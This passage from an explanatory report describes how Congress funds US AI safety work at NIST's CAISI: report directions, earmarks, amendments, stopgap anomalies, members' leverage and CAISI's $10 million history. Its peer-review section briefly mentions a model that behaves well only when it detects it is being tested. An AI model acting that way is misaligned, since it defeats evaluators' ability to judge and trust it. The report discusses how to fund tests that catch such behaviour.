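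To give a briefing, Treasury would have to make someone responsible for the question, and that person would probably have to find out what banks and AI developers already know. A member of Congress could then cite the answers when asking for money, though the briefing itself wouldn't test a model or repair a bank's software. Such directions are common, and Congress has already used some for AI. In FY2026 it gave Treasury 270 days to report on its use of AI in sanctions and anti-money-laundering work, according to Mondaq, and gave the Federal Communications Commission 60 days to provide a briefing on illegal AI-generated robocalls.

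The main weakness of such a direction is that officials can satisfy it with a closed-door presentation with little substance. Treasury could also deliver the briefing after the usual spring deadlines for FY2028 requests. It would have until 9 June 2027 if the bill became law on 11 December, and until late September if the bill became law at the end of March. The direction is still only a proposal, and the negotiators could drop it.

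### One $20 million request in three forms

Suppose a member wants CAISI to spend $20 million on testing whether advanced AI models can break into computer networks. The subcommittee could write this (invented) request in three ways, each using money from NIST's research account:

- In the bill: "Provided, That of the amounts made available under this heading, not less than $20,000,000 shall be for testing the cyber capabilities of advanced AI models by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation."
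- In the bill: "Provided, That of the amounts made available under this heading, up to $20,000,000 may be used for" the same tests.
- In the committee report: "Within the funds provided, the Committee directs NIST to spend $20,000,000 on" the same tests.

The table shows what NIST could lawfully do with each, assuming that nothing else in the act restricts the money and no clause makes the report binding.

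| Wording | Spend nothing on the tests | Spend $12 million | Spend $30 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill, "not less than" | No | No | Yes |
| Bill, "up to" | Yes | Yes | No |
| Report, "directs" | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A $20 million minimum for the tests would require NIST to pay for them even if its director thought quantum research was a better use of the money. Because the money would be set aside for the tests, CAISI couldn't count other work, such as writing technical standards, toward the $20 million. If the wording gave the money to CAISI without naming the tests, CAISI could choose which of its work to spend it on.

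The "up to" version is also law, but it guarantees CAISI nothing. It would mainly help if someone doubted that NIST was allowed to pay for such tests. The report version doesn't legally bind NIST, but NIST would normally expect the committee to ask where the $20 million went. So CAISI would probably get more money from the report version than from the "up to" version. If the committee wrote "encourages" instead of "directs", NIST's legal position would be the same, but NIST could more easily spend only a token amount.

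None of the three versions raises the account's total, so unless the member wins that separately, NIST's other research will pay for the tests.

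## Earmarks for named projects

A member who wants to fund AI safety work at a particular university, rather than at a federal office like CAISI, needs an *earmark*, which is money a member requests for a named project or recipient. The House calls it "community project funding" and the Senate calls it "congressionally directed spending". A typical earmark is $1 million or $2 million, which is tiny in the federal budget but large next to CAISI's $10 million.

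### The ban and the return

Earmarks had a bad reputation by the 2000s. Scandals over them sent one legislator, a few congressional staff members and some lobbyists to prison, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs minibus spending bill with $6.5 billion in earmarks*. Congress first responded with tighter rules. By FY2008 it had to list the members behind each earmark, according to Citizens Against Government Waste's *2026 Congressional Pig Book* (2026), an annual survey critical of earmarks. Congress banned earmarks in 2011 and brought them back in 2021, starting with the FY2022 bills.

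Earmarks disappeared again for a year in FY2025, when the full-year continuing resolution left them out. This removed about $1.1 billion from the CJS bill, by the Congressional Research Service's figures. As of 4 December 2026, the FY2027 earmarks existed only in draft bills, and another full-year continuing resolution would probably drop them too.

### Who can ask, and for what

The table gives the main rules for FY2027. The House column draws on *Community Project Funding Guidance* from Rep. Sylvia Garcia's office and the *FY27 Escobar CPF Resource Guide* from Rep. Escobar's office. The Senate column draws on Steptoe's newsletter and *Appropriations Requests* from Sen. Klobuchar's office.

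| | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on all earmarks | 0.5% of discretionary spending | 1% of discretionary spending |
| Requests per member | 20 across all bills | 65 in each of two bills (transport and housing; labour, health and education) |
| Recipients | Governments and non-profits | No for-profit companies |
| Disclosure | Recipient, address, amount, purpose and justification | Public posting within 15 days of the subcommittee's deadline |

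The House limit was 15 requests until this year. Tom Cole, who chairs the House committee, said the increase would give members "more options", but the overall cap stayed the same, according to Roll Call's *Labor HHS Education earmarks are back in House with limits* (2026). Members can therefore submit more requests for the same share of the budget.

Both chambers try to prevent self-dealing. Senators, for example, must certify that neither they nor their immediate families have a financial interest in a project, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Appropriations Requests and Congressionally Directed Spending*. The committee also publishes a chart of every senator's requests, which an AI safety group can use to find senators who have already asked for money for AI projects.

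The House also requires members to explain in writing which existing federal law authorizes each project they request. According to guidance from Rep. Mills's office, a NIST project must fit the agency's functions under section 272 of title 15 of the US Code. A laboratory that develops ways to measure the reliability of AI systems should meet this requirement fairly easily, because measurement is NIST's main work.

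The same guidance lists only five accounts in the CJS bill that accept House earmarks: NIST's research account, a coastal programme, two Justice Department grant programmes and a NASA support account. The National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's academic AI research, isn't on the list. The House accepts no earmarks in the defence bill or three others. For FY2027 the Senate also stopped accepting Energy Department earmarks, which had been worth nearly $100 million the year before (Picon, 2026, *Senate makes energy projects ineligible for earmarks*). NIST's research account is therefore the most obvious place for an AI safety earmark.

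A request that meets all these rules can still fail. House members asked for $23.4 billion in earmarks for FY2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *The top five House Republicans and Democrats* (2025). The House's draft bills included just under $8 billion, about a third of the amount requested, according to Roll Call's *Republicans appropriators dominate House earmarks* (2025).

### How much money there is, and who gets it

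Congress funded more than 8,400 earmarks worth over $15.7 billion in FY2026, according to *Lawmakers rake in earmarks for water, energy projects* (Picon, 2026). They averaged about $1.9 million and made up about 0.9% of discretionary budget authority. Citizens Against Government Waste puts the total at $23.7 billion, apparently because it counts more kinds of spending as earmarks.

The House's FY2027 bills contain 6,694 projects worth $8.2 billion, or about $19 million per House seat, but members don't get equal shares. Cole has $188.4 million and Steve Scalise, the second-ranking House Republican, has $186.5 million, according to a CQ Roll Call tally reported in Gulf Today's *Top GOP appropriators dominate earmarks in House bills* (2026). Republicans have about 39% of the projects and 59% of the money, so their average project is worth about $1.9 million, compared with about $0.8 million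 for Democrats. If the new Democratic majority writes the final bills, it may well shift this balance.

### One-third of NIST's research account

*Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies*, the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' summary of the FY2027 bill, lists $725 million for NIST research outside community projects (earmarks), $119 million less than in FY2026. NIST must therefore have had about $844 million for its own research in FY2026. The whole account was $1.249 billion that year, which leaves about $405 million for earmarks.

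Other records confirm this. *NIST Budget Update*, a presentation by two NIST officials (Gates and Szakal, 2026), gives the same split. The official project list in the Congressional Record (2026) has 239 entries for the account, totaling $405,331,366. The White House budget office set aside exactly that amount for "external projects" when it released the account's money to NIST, according to OpenOMB's *Scientific and Technical Research and Services*.

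| NIST's research account, $ million | FY2024 | FY2025 | FY2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's own research | 857.2 | 857.2 | 843.9 |
| Earmarks | 222.8 | 0 | 405.3 |
| Total | 1,080.0 | 857.2 | 1,249.2 |

Earmarks made up 32% of the account in FY2026, about 40 times CAISI's funding. The account has grown since FY2024 only because of earmarks, as funding for NIST's own research fell by $13 million. NIST planned to protect priorities such as cybersecurity and standards for emerging technologies, and to spread the cut across its other work.

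Excluding earmarks changes some of the larger budget figures. The 42% cut that the administration requested for FY2027, for example, is about 14% when measured against what NIST had for its own research, which is still a serious cut. The American Institute of Physics leaves earmarks out of most of its NIST budget charts, as its *FY2026 National Institute of Standards and Technology* (2025) explains. A member of Congress who wants to move money to CAISI from elsewhere in the account has about $844 million to draw on, because the rest is already earmarked for named recipients.

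It's unclear whether earmarks take money from NIST's own research. They share the subcommittee's spending ceiling with everything else in the bill, and in FY2026 they grew while NIST's research budget shrank. But when Congress dropped earmarks in FY2025, NIST's research budget didn't change. The $223 million didn't go to NIST's laboratories, so cutting earmarks wouldn't necessarily free money for CAISI.

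A single earmark can be as large as CAISI's whole budget. Senator Murray obtained $10 million from the account for secure computing and data infrastructure at the University of Washington. NIST's construction account had another $257.9 million in earmarks for ten projects, all requested by senators. The largest was Senator Mitch McConnell's $70 million for a bioscience centre at the University of Louisville.

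### The AI earmarks in the FY2026 act

Nineteen of the 239 projects in the research account have AI in their titles. Together they received about $30.4 million, three times CAISI's funding. Most have little to do with safety. The University of Alabama in Huntsville got $4.2 million for an AI research facility for space and defence, Arkansas State University got $2.1 million for work on steel manufacturing, and the cancer centre City of Hope got $1.98 million to use generative AI for prevention and early detection.

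Four titles describe the AI as trustworthy, safe or secure. Together these projects received about $7.5 million.

| Recipient | Project | Amount | Requested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Tulsa | Cooperative and Secure Physical AI Systems | $3,000,000 | Sen. Mullin |
| Michigan Technological University | Safe and Secure AI Manufacturing Implementation Program | $2,000,000 | Sens. Peters and Slotkin |
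| Old Dominion University | Center of Excellence in Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence | $1,500,000 | Sens. Kaine and Warner |
| Grand Valley State University | West Michigan Trustworthy AI Consortium | $1,031,000 | Rep. Scholten and Sen. Slotkin |

Titles are weak evidence of what the money will pay for. The Michigan Tech programme could mostly help factories adopt AI, for example, and "trustworthy" can cover anything from tests for dangerous capabilities to a course on office software. None of the nineteen titles mentions testing advanced models. The amount that went to AI safety in the narrow sense could therefore be well below $7.5 million, or even close to zero. The list does show that members of both parties will request funding for this kind of project.

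The amounts also suggest that a sponsor's party can matter more than a project's cost. Dozens of House Democrats' projects in the account received exactly $1,031,000, the median for the whole list, while at least ten House Republicans' projects received exactly $4.2 million. The subcommittee appears to have used standard amounts. A university planning a $3 million laboratory with a minority-party sponsor should probably expect about a third of that.

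### What an AI safety earmark could buy

An earmark could help set up a university laboratory that tests AI models. According to guidance from Sen. Booker's office, the Senate limited FY2026 projects in NIST's research account to equipment, initial salaries and some contracting, and required a clear link to one of NIST's research programmes. Within those limits, a laboratory could buy servers and pay a few researchers to build tests, such as one of how well a model can find software flaws. A non-profit research group could apply on similar terms, but an AI company couldn't.

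Once the earmark is in the act, the university still has to apply to NIST for the money, and its application must match the proposal it gave the member of Congress, according to NIST's *CIPP FAQ*. A proposal for a general AI centre could therefore make it hard to spend the money on safety testing later, so the university needs to describe the tests before the member files the request. For FY2027, the House deadline for CJS earmarks was 19 March, so a university needed a usable plan by early March at the latest.

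An earmark can't pay for a national testing programme or for CAISI's staff, because NIST passes earmarked money to outside organisations. Either would need a programmatic request. An earmark also can't commit Congress to funding a project in future years, since House requests can cover only one year. A university could hire five researchers with its first grant and then have to let them go if nobody else took over their salaries. Members from other states have little reason to help keep the project going, and the original sponsor may have left Congress.

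Even a successful laboratory might contribute less than expected for its budget. It would have to negotiate its own access to unreleased models, and no federal agency would have to act on its results. Ten universities with $1 million each would probably duplicate some of each other's work, while a single office with $10 million could coordinate it. But this comparison is useful only if a member could have won the money for CAISI instead. A member without a seat on the subcommittee may well have a better chance of getting $1 million for a university at home.

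### Earmarks and peer review

The usual objection to research earmarks is that nobody compares them with other proposals. In *peer review*, independent experts judge competing applications on their scientific merit, and the funding agency picks among the best. NIST's *FY26 STRS Construction NOFO* (2026), which invites applications for the FY2026 construction projects, offers a "non-competitive award" open only to the recipients Congress named. The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower spending, argues in *Tracking Congress's FY2026 Earmarks* that "political influence rather than merit-based evaluation" determines where such money goes.

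Defenders reply that elected members know what their districts need and have the right to decide. Rep. Lauren Boebert argued that her constituents pay federal taxes and should see the money benefit their communities, according to Fox News' *Sen. McCormick fires back at Schumer after billions cut from congressional spending*. Rep. Thomas Massie, usually a critic of federal spending, defended his airport projects by arguing that the Constitution lets Congress direct infrastructure money. The House committee also does some screening, requiring projects to show community support and fit an existing law.

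The distribution of the money counts against the argument from local knowledge. Cole has about ten times the average amount, but he presumably doesn't understand his district ten times better than the average member understands theirs. His position as a committee chair is a more likely explanation. His projects may still be good ones, since a town can badly need a water main whatever position its representative holds.

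The peer-review objection seems stronger for AI safety than for roads or police radios. A member's office can find out whether a local college has working laboratory equipment, but it would have much more trouble judging whether a proposed test would catch a model that behaves well only when it detects that someone is testing it. The answer also has little to do with where the laboratory is. Besides wasting money, a bad test could lead people to trust a model they shouldn't.

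The case for earmarks is stronger when the money goes to equipment, because a computing cluster is useful even if the first project that uses it fails. A member of Congress could also reduce the risk of failure by sponsoring a group whose AI safety research has already won competitive grants. If no local group has that record, the member could file a programmatic request for a competitive grant programme and let expert reviewers choose the laboratories, though the money might go to another state.

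## Amendments, final negotiations and stopgap bills

The subcommittee chair's draft settles most requests, whether for a local laboratory or a national grant programme. Members can still win or lose an item later, at the committee's markup, on the floor, in the talks over the final text, or in the stopgap bills that Congress passes when it misses its deadline.

### The chair's text and the committee markup

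At a markup, the chair usually combines the changes he or she has already accepted into a *manager's amendment*, which the committee adopts in one vote. At the markup of the FY2027 CJS bill, subcommittee chairman Hal Rogers offered a manager's amendment with bipartisan technical changes to the bill and its report. He also offered a package of Republican proposals on subjects such as gun rights and prisons. Both passed by voice vote, according to the House Appropriations Committee.

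The committee adopted five other amendments that day, all from Democrats. Four passed by voice vote, on subjects such as small businesses and help for crime victims. The fifth, which restricts the purchase of data from third-party brokers, passed 32 to 25, so it must have had Republican support.

None of the committee's descriptions of these amendments mentions extra money. The majority rejected amendments without offsets, as well as some that it thought would add duplicative rules or studies. An AI safety amendment could therefore fail even if it only required a report. A member who wants a sentence about CAISI should probably ask Rogers's staff to put it in the manager's amendment, where it wouldn't need a separate debate.

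### Offsets on the House floor

A member who gets nothing in committee can offer an amendment on the House floor if the Rules Committee allows it. House rules, reproduced in Budget Counsel's *Clause 2 of Rule XXI*, also ban unauthorized appropriations in amendments, except for work already in progress. More money for CAISI would probably be easier to defend under this rule than a new grant programme that no law authorizes.

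The amendment also has to fit under the bill's ceiling, so members usually pair an increase with a cut. The Congressional Research Service's *House Offset Amendments to Appropriations Bills* (2019) describes two ways to do this. A *clause 2(f) amendment* makes both changes at once in the body of the bill and cannot raise the bill's total budget authority or outlays. A *reachback amendment* adds a section at the end that changes sums earlier in the bill. It might not have to offset outlays, and can pay for an increase by trimming every account. But the House typically takes up reachback amendments later, when other members may already have used the most convenient cuts.

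Offsetting the outlays from a funding increase may require a larger cut elsewhere, because accounts spend at different speeds. Suppose, using invented percentages, that NIST's research account spends 70% of new money in the first year and its construction account spends 20%. An extra $10 million for research would add $7 million to that year's outlays. A clause 2(f) amendment would have to cut construction by $35 million to offset them.

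An amendment that passes may still change only the total for NIST's research account. The sponsor can say in debate that the money is for CAISI, which gives NIST a reason to spend it there but no legal duty to do so. Members sometimes cut and restore the same sum in one account just to make such a statement.

### Objections in the Senate

Under Senate Rule XVI, printed in the *United States Senate Manual, 112th Congress*, a single senator can often stop a floor amendment that increases an appropriation or adds a new one by objecting to it. The rule exempts amendments that carry out an existing law and those backed by the Appropriations Committee or the committee responsible for the subject. For NIST, that is the Senate Commerce Committee, so its chair can help a CAISI amendment get past an objection.

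The same rule restricts *legislation* on an appropriations bill, meaning provisions that change the law rather than provide money. A requirement that AI companies submit their models for testing would count as legislation, but a larger sum for CAISI wouldn't. Whether senators can use the rule may depend on how the majority leader brings up the bill. In December 2025, the Senate was considering a package that included the CJS bill. If Majority Leader John Thune offered the package as an amendment to the defence spending bill, any senator could strike legislative provisions from it without a direct vote on them, according to Legislative Procedure's *How to Find Rule XVI Violations in Minibus* (2025).

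A senator who has lost in committee can also bargain by threatening to delay the whole bill.

### The FBI headquarters amendment

An amendment to the CJS bill about the FBI's headquarters went through almost every stage of this process in 2025. In 2023 the General Services Administration, which manages federal property, chose Greenbelt, Maryland, as the site of a new headquarters. In July 2025 the Trump administration announced that the FBI would move to the Ronald Reagan Building in downtown Washington instead. Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, the top Democrat on the Senate CJS subcommittee, forced the subcommittee to hold a markup on the issue, according to Bloomberg Government's *Van Hollen Will Try to Block FBI Headquarters Plan* (2025).

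The next day, 10 July, he offered an amendment in the full committee to block money for any site other than Greenbelt. It passed 15 to 14 because Senator Lisa Murkowski, a Republican, voted with the Democrats (Roll Call's *FBI headquarters fight stymies spending bill in Senate* (2025)).

Republicans who had supported the bill began to switch their votes after Van Hollen's amendment passed. Axios put the initial vote on the bill at 21 to 6. Senator Markwayne Mullin called the amendment a "poison pill", and Senator John Hoeven said Republicans couldn't support a bill that stopped a move they favoured. Susan Collins, the committee's chair, ended the meeting without an agreement.

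Murkowski changed her mind over the following week after talking to the FBI's director, Kash Patel. She still had reservations about the move, but she didn't want to lock the FBI into Greenbelt, States Newsroom reported in *US Senate spending panel axes provision moving FBI headquarters to Maryland* (2025). Van Hollen complained that he wasn't included in the meeting between Patel and some Republican senators. On 17 July the committee voted 15 to 14 to remove his amendment and then approved the bill. Axios and Bloomberg Government's *Senators Advance Funding Bills Despite FBI Headquarters Rift* (2025) give the final vote as 19 to 10, while States Newsroom gives 20 to 9.

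Two weeks later, Senate leaders tried to include the CJS bill in a four-bill package, but Senator Chris Van Hollen objected and the attempt failed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Fails to Tee Up Vote to Fund Justice Dept* (2025). The final act, which became law the following January, contains a weaker condition on the move. Before spending redirected construction money on the headquarters, the FBI must send the Appropriations Committees a finished architectural and engineering plan, including a security plan, according to his office's *Van Hollen Statement on Senate Passage of Commerce, Justice, Science*.

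It's hard to know how much his objection helped, because as the subcommittee's top Democrat he would have negotiated the final bill anyway. But he did much better than a member would expect to after just losing a committee vote.

A CAISI amendment that added $10 million with an offset probably wouldn't make anyone abandon the whole bill. An amendment that stopped the administration from doing something it wanted, such as closing CAISI or moving its staff to other work, would be riskier. Its sponsor might need more than one spare vote to keep a majority through a week of pressure from officials.

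### The final negotiations

The chairs and ranking members (the top minority-party members) of the two CJS subcommittees usually negotiate most of the final text. Disputes they can't settle go to the leaders of the full committees, and the hardest go to the party leaders. These talks are private, and negotiators can drop an item without a vote.

Van Hollen lost another amendment this way. It would have required the Justice Department to preserve its records on Jeffrey Epstein and report on them to Congress, and the Senate committee had approved it unanimously. Van Hollen said Republicans removed the requirement "behind closed doors" and then refused to hold a floor vote on restoring it. He also said the negotiators dropped nearly 100 Republican policy provisions from the bill.

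Committee approval, even if unanimous, does little to protect a CAISI provision that appears in only one chamber's bill or report. Its supporters need at least one negotiator who would give up something else to keep it, and they should ask for that commitment before the talks start. A provision in both versions is presumably safer, because someone would have to propose removing it.

### Which members have the most leverage

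This suggests a rough ranking for an item the size of CAISI's budget:

| Rank | Members | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | CJS subcommittee chairs and ranking members | Draft or negotiate the text from the first version to the last |
| 2 | Other appropriators | Offer amendments and vote at markup |
| 3 | Party leaders | Choose which bills reach the floor and settle the last disputes |
| 4 | Chairs of authorizing committees | Write the laws behind a programme and support amendments to fund it |
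| 5 | Everyone else | File requests, offer floor amendments and withhold votes |

The leaders of the full Appropriations Committees also belong near the top because they divide the money among the subcommittees. For a large or controversial item, party leaders would probably come first.

Earmark totals seem to support the ranking. In the House's FY2026 bills, seven of the ten members with the most earmark money were Republican appropriators, according to Roll Call. Rogers came second with $141 million. But these totals can't show that a committee seat gets a member more money, because members who are already good at getting money, or whose states need more of it, may also be more likely to seek a seat.

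Berry and Fowler (2016), in *Cardinals or Clerics?*, tried to separate the two explanations. They used decades of data on federal outlays and committee assignments to measure how funding for a member's constituents changed when the member joined or left a committee. They compared this with the change over the same period for members whose positions stayed the same. Suppose (again with invented figures) that funding rises from $200 million to $210 million for the states of senators who join Appropriations, and from $90 million to $100 million for other senators' states. Both groups gained $10 million, so joining the committee made no difference, even though comparing only the final amounts would suggest that a seat is worth $110 million.

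The real data gave a similar result. In the Congresses of 2007 to 2010, senators on Appropriations secured more than twice as much earmark money as other senators, according to Berry and Fowler's (2015) summary of the paper. But senators who joined the committee in 2009 were already getting almost as much as its members before they joined. Across federal spending as a whole, an Appropriations seat made no detectable difference. Nor did a subcommittee seat, even for programmes that the subcommittee funded.

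The exceptions were the leaders of the Appropriations subcommittees, known in Congress as "cardinals". They brought home significantly more money, but only from programmes under their own subcommittee. The 2015 summary includes ranking minority members in this group, while the published abstract names only the chairs. The Democratic minority's subcommittee leaders fared badly in the House's FY2026 bills, with James Clyburn the highest-placed at number 43.

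Berry and Fowler then looked at influence beyond spending. *Congressional committees, legislative influence, and the hegemony of chairs* (2018) uses three measures: how far members' own bills advanced, how much campaign money members received, and how much clients paid lobbyists who had once worked for those members. Ordinary committee seats again made little difference, but becoming a chair increased a member's influence considerably. In *Congressional committee membership is less important than previously thought* (2016), they suggest that chairs have more influence because they control most committee staff and can schedule or block hearings and markups.

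The finding about ordinary appropriators is less secure. In *Measuring the Influence of Political Actors on the Federal Budget* (2020), Hammond and Rosenstiel argued that outlays are a poor measure of legislators' decisions because they come after the appropriations that permit them and also reflect other people's decisions, such as an agency's choice of where to spend a lump sum. They repeated the analysis for military construction with both kinds of data. The spending data again showed no effect, but the appropriations data gave strong evidence that members used their committee positions to direct money to their own constituencies.

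This objection seems right here, because a member trying to fund CAISI needs to change the appropriation. But military construction bills list projects by place, which makes it unusually easy for members to direct that money home. An ordinary appropriator may have much less control over how NIST divides a lump sum.

Comparing members' earmarks before and after they join the Appropriations Committee can also mislead if they start requesting more at the same time. Representative Mark Alford requested no earmarks in one cycle, joined the committee, and got $22.8 million in the next. Some of that money must be due to his decision to ask.

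There is less evidence on party leaders. LSE's *In Congress committees are still at the center of pork barrel politics* favours the theory that committees shape earmarks over the theory that leaders use them to protect vulnerable members. This is consistent with ranking leaders below the subcommittee chairs in the table, but the evidence covers only local projects.

These spending studies all measure money for a member's own state or district, whereas CAISI is a national programme. The first row of the table is the best supported, because several studies agree that chairs are influential, and chairs also control the drafting. The order of the next three rows is mostly a judgment about procedure. An ordinary appropriator can force a vote on CAISI at markup, which other members can't, but may not have much more influence than they do after that.

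The people in the first row will change in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. Van Hollen would be the natural choice to chair the Senate CJS subcommittee if he stays on it. He has a strong reason to defend NIST's budget because its main campus is in his state, Maryland, but he wouldn't necessarily favour CAISI over NIST's other laboratories.

### Adding a programme to a stopgap

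If Congress funds NIST through another continuing resolution, a new programme will have no previous funding for the stopgap to continue, and it will come under the usual ban on "new starts". The Congressional Research Service's *Continuing Resolutions* (2025) quotes a typical ban from the first FY2012 stopgap, which barred agencies from using its money to "initiate or resume" any activity that lacked funding the year before.

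Before FY2018 began, the Defense Department identified about 75 weapons programmes that such a ban would delay, according to the Congressional Research Service.

CAISI could probably add a new test to its existing evaluations under such a ban, but NIST probably couldn't launch a separate grant programme for university AI safety laboratories. Stopgaps also typically bar agencies from making grants that would limit Congress's choices in the final bill. NIST might be able to start something new with money left over from earlier years, which the ban doesn't always cover.

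Congress can get around both obstacles with an *anomaly*, an exception for a particular account or activity. An anomaly can change how much money an activity gets, how long the money is available or what the agency may use it for. The FY2012 stopgap, for example, gave a small nuclear safety board its own annual rate of $29.13 million. An anomaly for a new AI testing programme could read (invented wording): "Notwithstanding sections 101 and 104, amounts are provided for the testing of advanced AI models by the National Institute of Standards and Technology at a rate for operations of $20,000,000." In the FY2012 law, section 101 set the funding rate and section 104 contained the ban, so the clause would have to override both.

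The rate is annual, so NIST wouldn't get the whole $20 million at once. A stopgap through 31 March would cover 182 of the year's 365 days and provide about $10 million. If the final act left the programme out, NIST would have to stop work on it, and that risk might make it reluctant to hire permanent staff.

The White House budget office normally sends Congress a list of the anomalies it wants, and the appropriators and party leaders decide which to include. The current administration asked for a large cut to NIST, so it seems unlikely to put a new testing programme on its list. Congress can add the programme anyway, but leaders who want a quick, simple stopgap have a reason to refuse.

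An anomaly is worth more the longer a stopgap lasts. From FY1998 to FY2025, interim stopgaps covered an average of 118 days a year before Congress finished its work. If the FY2027 stopgaps last until 31 March, they will have covered more days than in 26 of those 28 years. The full-year stopgap for FY2025 included anomalies for each of the twelve appropriations bills, so a new programme can receive a full year's money without a regular appropriations act.

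A stopgap can also change the law. The House's ban on legislation in appropriations bills doesn't apply to continuing resolutions, and the Senate's rule leaves considerable room for such provisions. A continuing resolution for FY1985 contained a major rewrite of federal criminal law. Congress could use a stopgap to make CAISI a permanent office, but opponents could threaten to hold up the whole bill over that provision.

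### Supplementals, the defence bill and reconciliation

A *supplemental appropriation* adds money during the year, usually after a disaster or for a war. Congress often designates it as emergency spending, which is usually exempt from the CJS ceiling. A serious cyberattack that used AI could prompt Congress to add testing money to a supplemental, and CAISI's supporters would be more likely to get that money if they already had a costed plan. But emergency money is usually temporary, so CAISI would still need continuing funds from the CJS bill.

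The annual defence authorization act is a better way to give a programme a legal basis. Like other authorizations, it generally provides no money, but Congress has passed one every year for decades, and members often attach bills to it that would never get floor time alone. The FY2021 act directed NIST to develop a framework for managing AI risks. A similar provision for CAISI could define its duties and suggest a funding level. It would also weaken the objection that no law authorizes the office's work. The Armed Services Committees lead on this bill, so their chairs have far more influence over it than the CJS appropriators do.

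*Budget reconciliation*, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate, can also provide the money, usually as mandatory spending that lasts for several years. Congress must first adopt a budget resolution instructing particular committees to write the bill. Every provision must have a real effect on the budget, so $100 million for AI testing could qualify, but a rule requiring companies to cooperate with the tests probably couldn't. The authorizing committees write most of the text, so the Senate Commerce Committee's chair would rank near the top for influence over NIST money. The Pentagon has already asked for reconciliation funds for AI infrastructure.

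This route looks difficult for the next two years. The Republican majorities have only weeks left, and the incoming Democratic majorities will need President Trump's signature on any reconciliation bill, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto.

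## How the federal AI testing centre got ten million dollars

In January 2024, four senators asked appropriators for $10 million for the office now called CAISI, and two months later Congress agreed to provide up to $10 million. CAISI has had about the same amount every year since, through a year-long stopgap funding law, a change of president and a change of name. Few other attempts by legislators to get federal money for AI safety have such a full public record.

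### An institute without its own money

The Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, just after President Biden issued an executive order on AI and in the same month as an international AI safety summit in Britain. It was an awkward time to look for money because FY2024 was already a month old and NIST was running on stopgap funding. The appropriators had drafted their bills before the institute existed, and the usual spring window for members' requests had closed.

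NIST therefore had to start the institute with money from its existing research account. Supporters who wanted Congress to fund it by name had one good chance left that year, the negotiation over the final bill.

### The letter from four senators

On Friday 5 January 2024, the senators wrote to the leaders of the Senate Appropriations Committee. The timing was nearly ideal because two days later congressional leaders agreed on overall spending for the year, which let appropriators start settling the individual bills.

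Accounts differ on who signed the request. Nextgov's *Lawmakers request extra $10M for NIST AI research* names two Republicans, Todd Young and Mike Rounds, and two Democrats, Martin Heinrich and Maria Cantwell. *"Group of Four" Call on Appropriators to Fund AI Safety Institute* (2024), a note by the law firm Akin, names Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, instead of Cantwell.

Cantwell, not Schumer, almost certainly signed the letter. Nextgov quoted from it, and the same four senators later described it as theirs in a joint statement, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*. Akin's note also wrongly places Heinrich in Minnesota instead of New Mexico, so it may have been rushed. Schumer had worked on AI with Rounds, Heinrich and Young during 2023, so Akin probably assumed the same group had written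 this letter.

Two of the signers held useful committee positions. Cantwell chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, which handles the laws governing NIST, and Heinrich sat on the Appropriations Committee.

The senators argued that the United States needed to fund this work to keep a leading role in setting AI safety standards. They wrote that they understood NIST "would use this initial funding" to hire staff, speed up its work on testing environments, pay for joint research and coordinate with companies. This suggests that someone at NIST or the Commerce Department had already told the senators' offices how NIST would spend the $10 million.

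The final CJS bill, which appropriators released in March, included "up to $10 million" for the institute, according to Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Funding*. That wording allowed NIST to give the institute less, but the four senators called it "$10 million in initial funding".

According to the senators, NIST planned to hire experts in measuring what models can do and in red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). It also planned a joint research centre and support for a consortium, which Schumer said had 200 companies and organisations.

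### A new name and the same sum

The full-year continuing resolution for FY2025 gave NIST no new instructions for dividing its research money, so Congress made no separate decision about the institute that year. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* puts the office's funding at $10 million in each of FY2024, FY2025 and FY2026. The FY2025 figure is plausible, because NIST could have continued the earlier amount, but it depends on that one news report.

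The Trump administration gave the institute its present name in 2025, but the institute's stated purpose seems to have changed more than its work. In 2024 Schumer said the office would help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of AI models and for authenticating AI-generated content. By June 2026, Gates and Szakal were presenting plans for CAISI to "accelerate AI innovation" and promote the adoption of American AI around the world. But they also listed testing related to cybersecurity and to chemical and biological threats, which is still AI safety work.

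### What the fiscal 2026 wording required

The administration's FY2026 budget request gave CAISI's supporters little help. It would have cut NIST's budget by $325 million, MeriTalk reported, and NIST (2025) listed "No increases requested" in its submission to Congress. Appropriators rejected the cut and released a final agreement on 5 January 2026, exactly two years after the senators' letter. The House passed it by 397 votes to 28 and the Senate by 82 to 15.

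In the joint explanatory statement, quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, the negotiators directed "no less than $55,000,000" to NIST's AI research and measurement science. Of that, "up to $10,000,000" was to expand the work through CAISI, "to advance AI research, standards, and testing".

NIST could follow both instructions by spending $55 million on AI research in its other laboratories and nothing on CAISI. Under these instructions, it could not give CAISI $20 million, even if it cancelled another AI project to free the money.

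The negotiators also directed NIST to evaluate American and Chinese AI capabilities and foreign models, according to MeriTalk. Some of this is AI safety work, such as testing whether a Chinese model would help someone build a weapon. Comparing how well each country's models do mathematics is not safety work, though the government may have good reasons to want to know. Since CAISI's money didn't grow, its staff will probably have less time for safety tests if they also make such comparisons.

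The rest of the package gave CAISI some protection. MeriTalk reported that agencies need congressional approval to eliminate a programme, relocate an office or cut more than 5% of a programme's staff or funding. It's unclear how the 5% limit would apply to CAISI, which has no line of its own in the act, only a maximum in the explanatory statement.

### The fiscal 2027 request and the two drafts

For FY2027 the administration asked to add $16.053 million to CAISI's budget, for a total of $27 million, and to create 34 new posts for NIST's AI work, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a background paper for a July hearing. Gates and Szakal gave the increase as from $11 million to $28 million. The two totals probably differ because the budget officials included $947,000 of adjustments to NIST's existing AI funding.

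Their starting figure of $11 million is also $1 million above the maximum in the FY2026 statement. The reason is unclear, but NIST may count some costs toward CAISI that the negotiators didn't have in mind.

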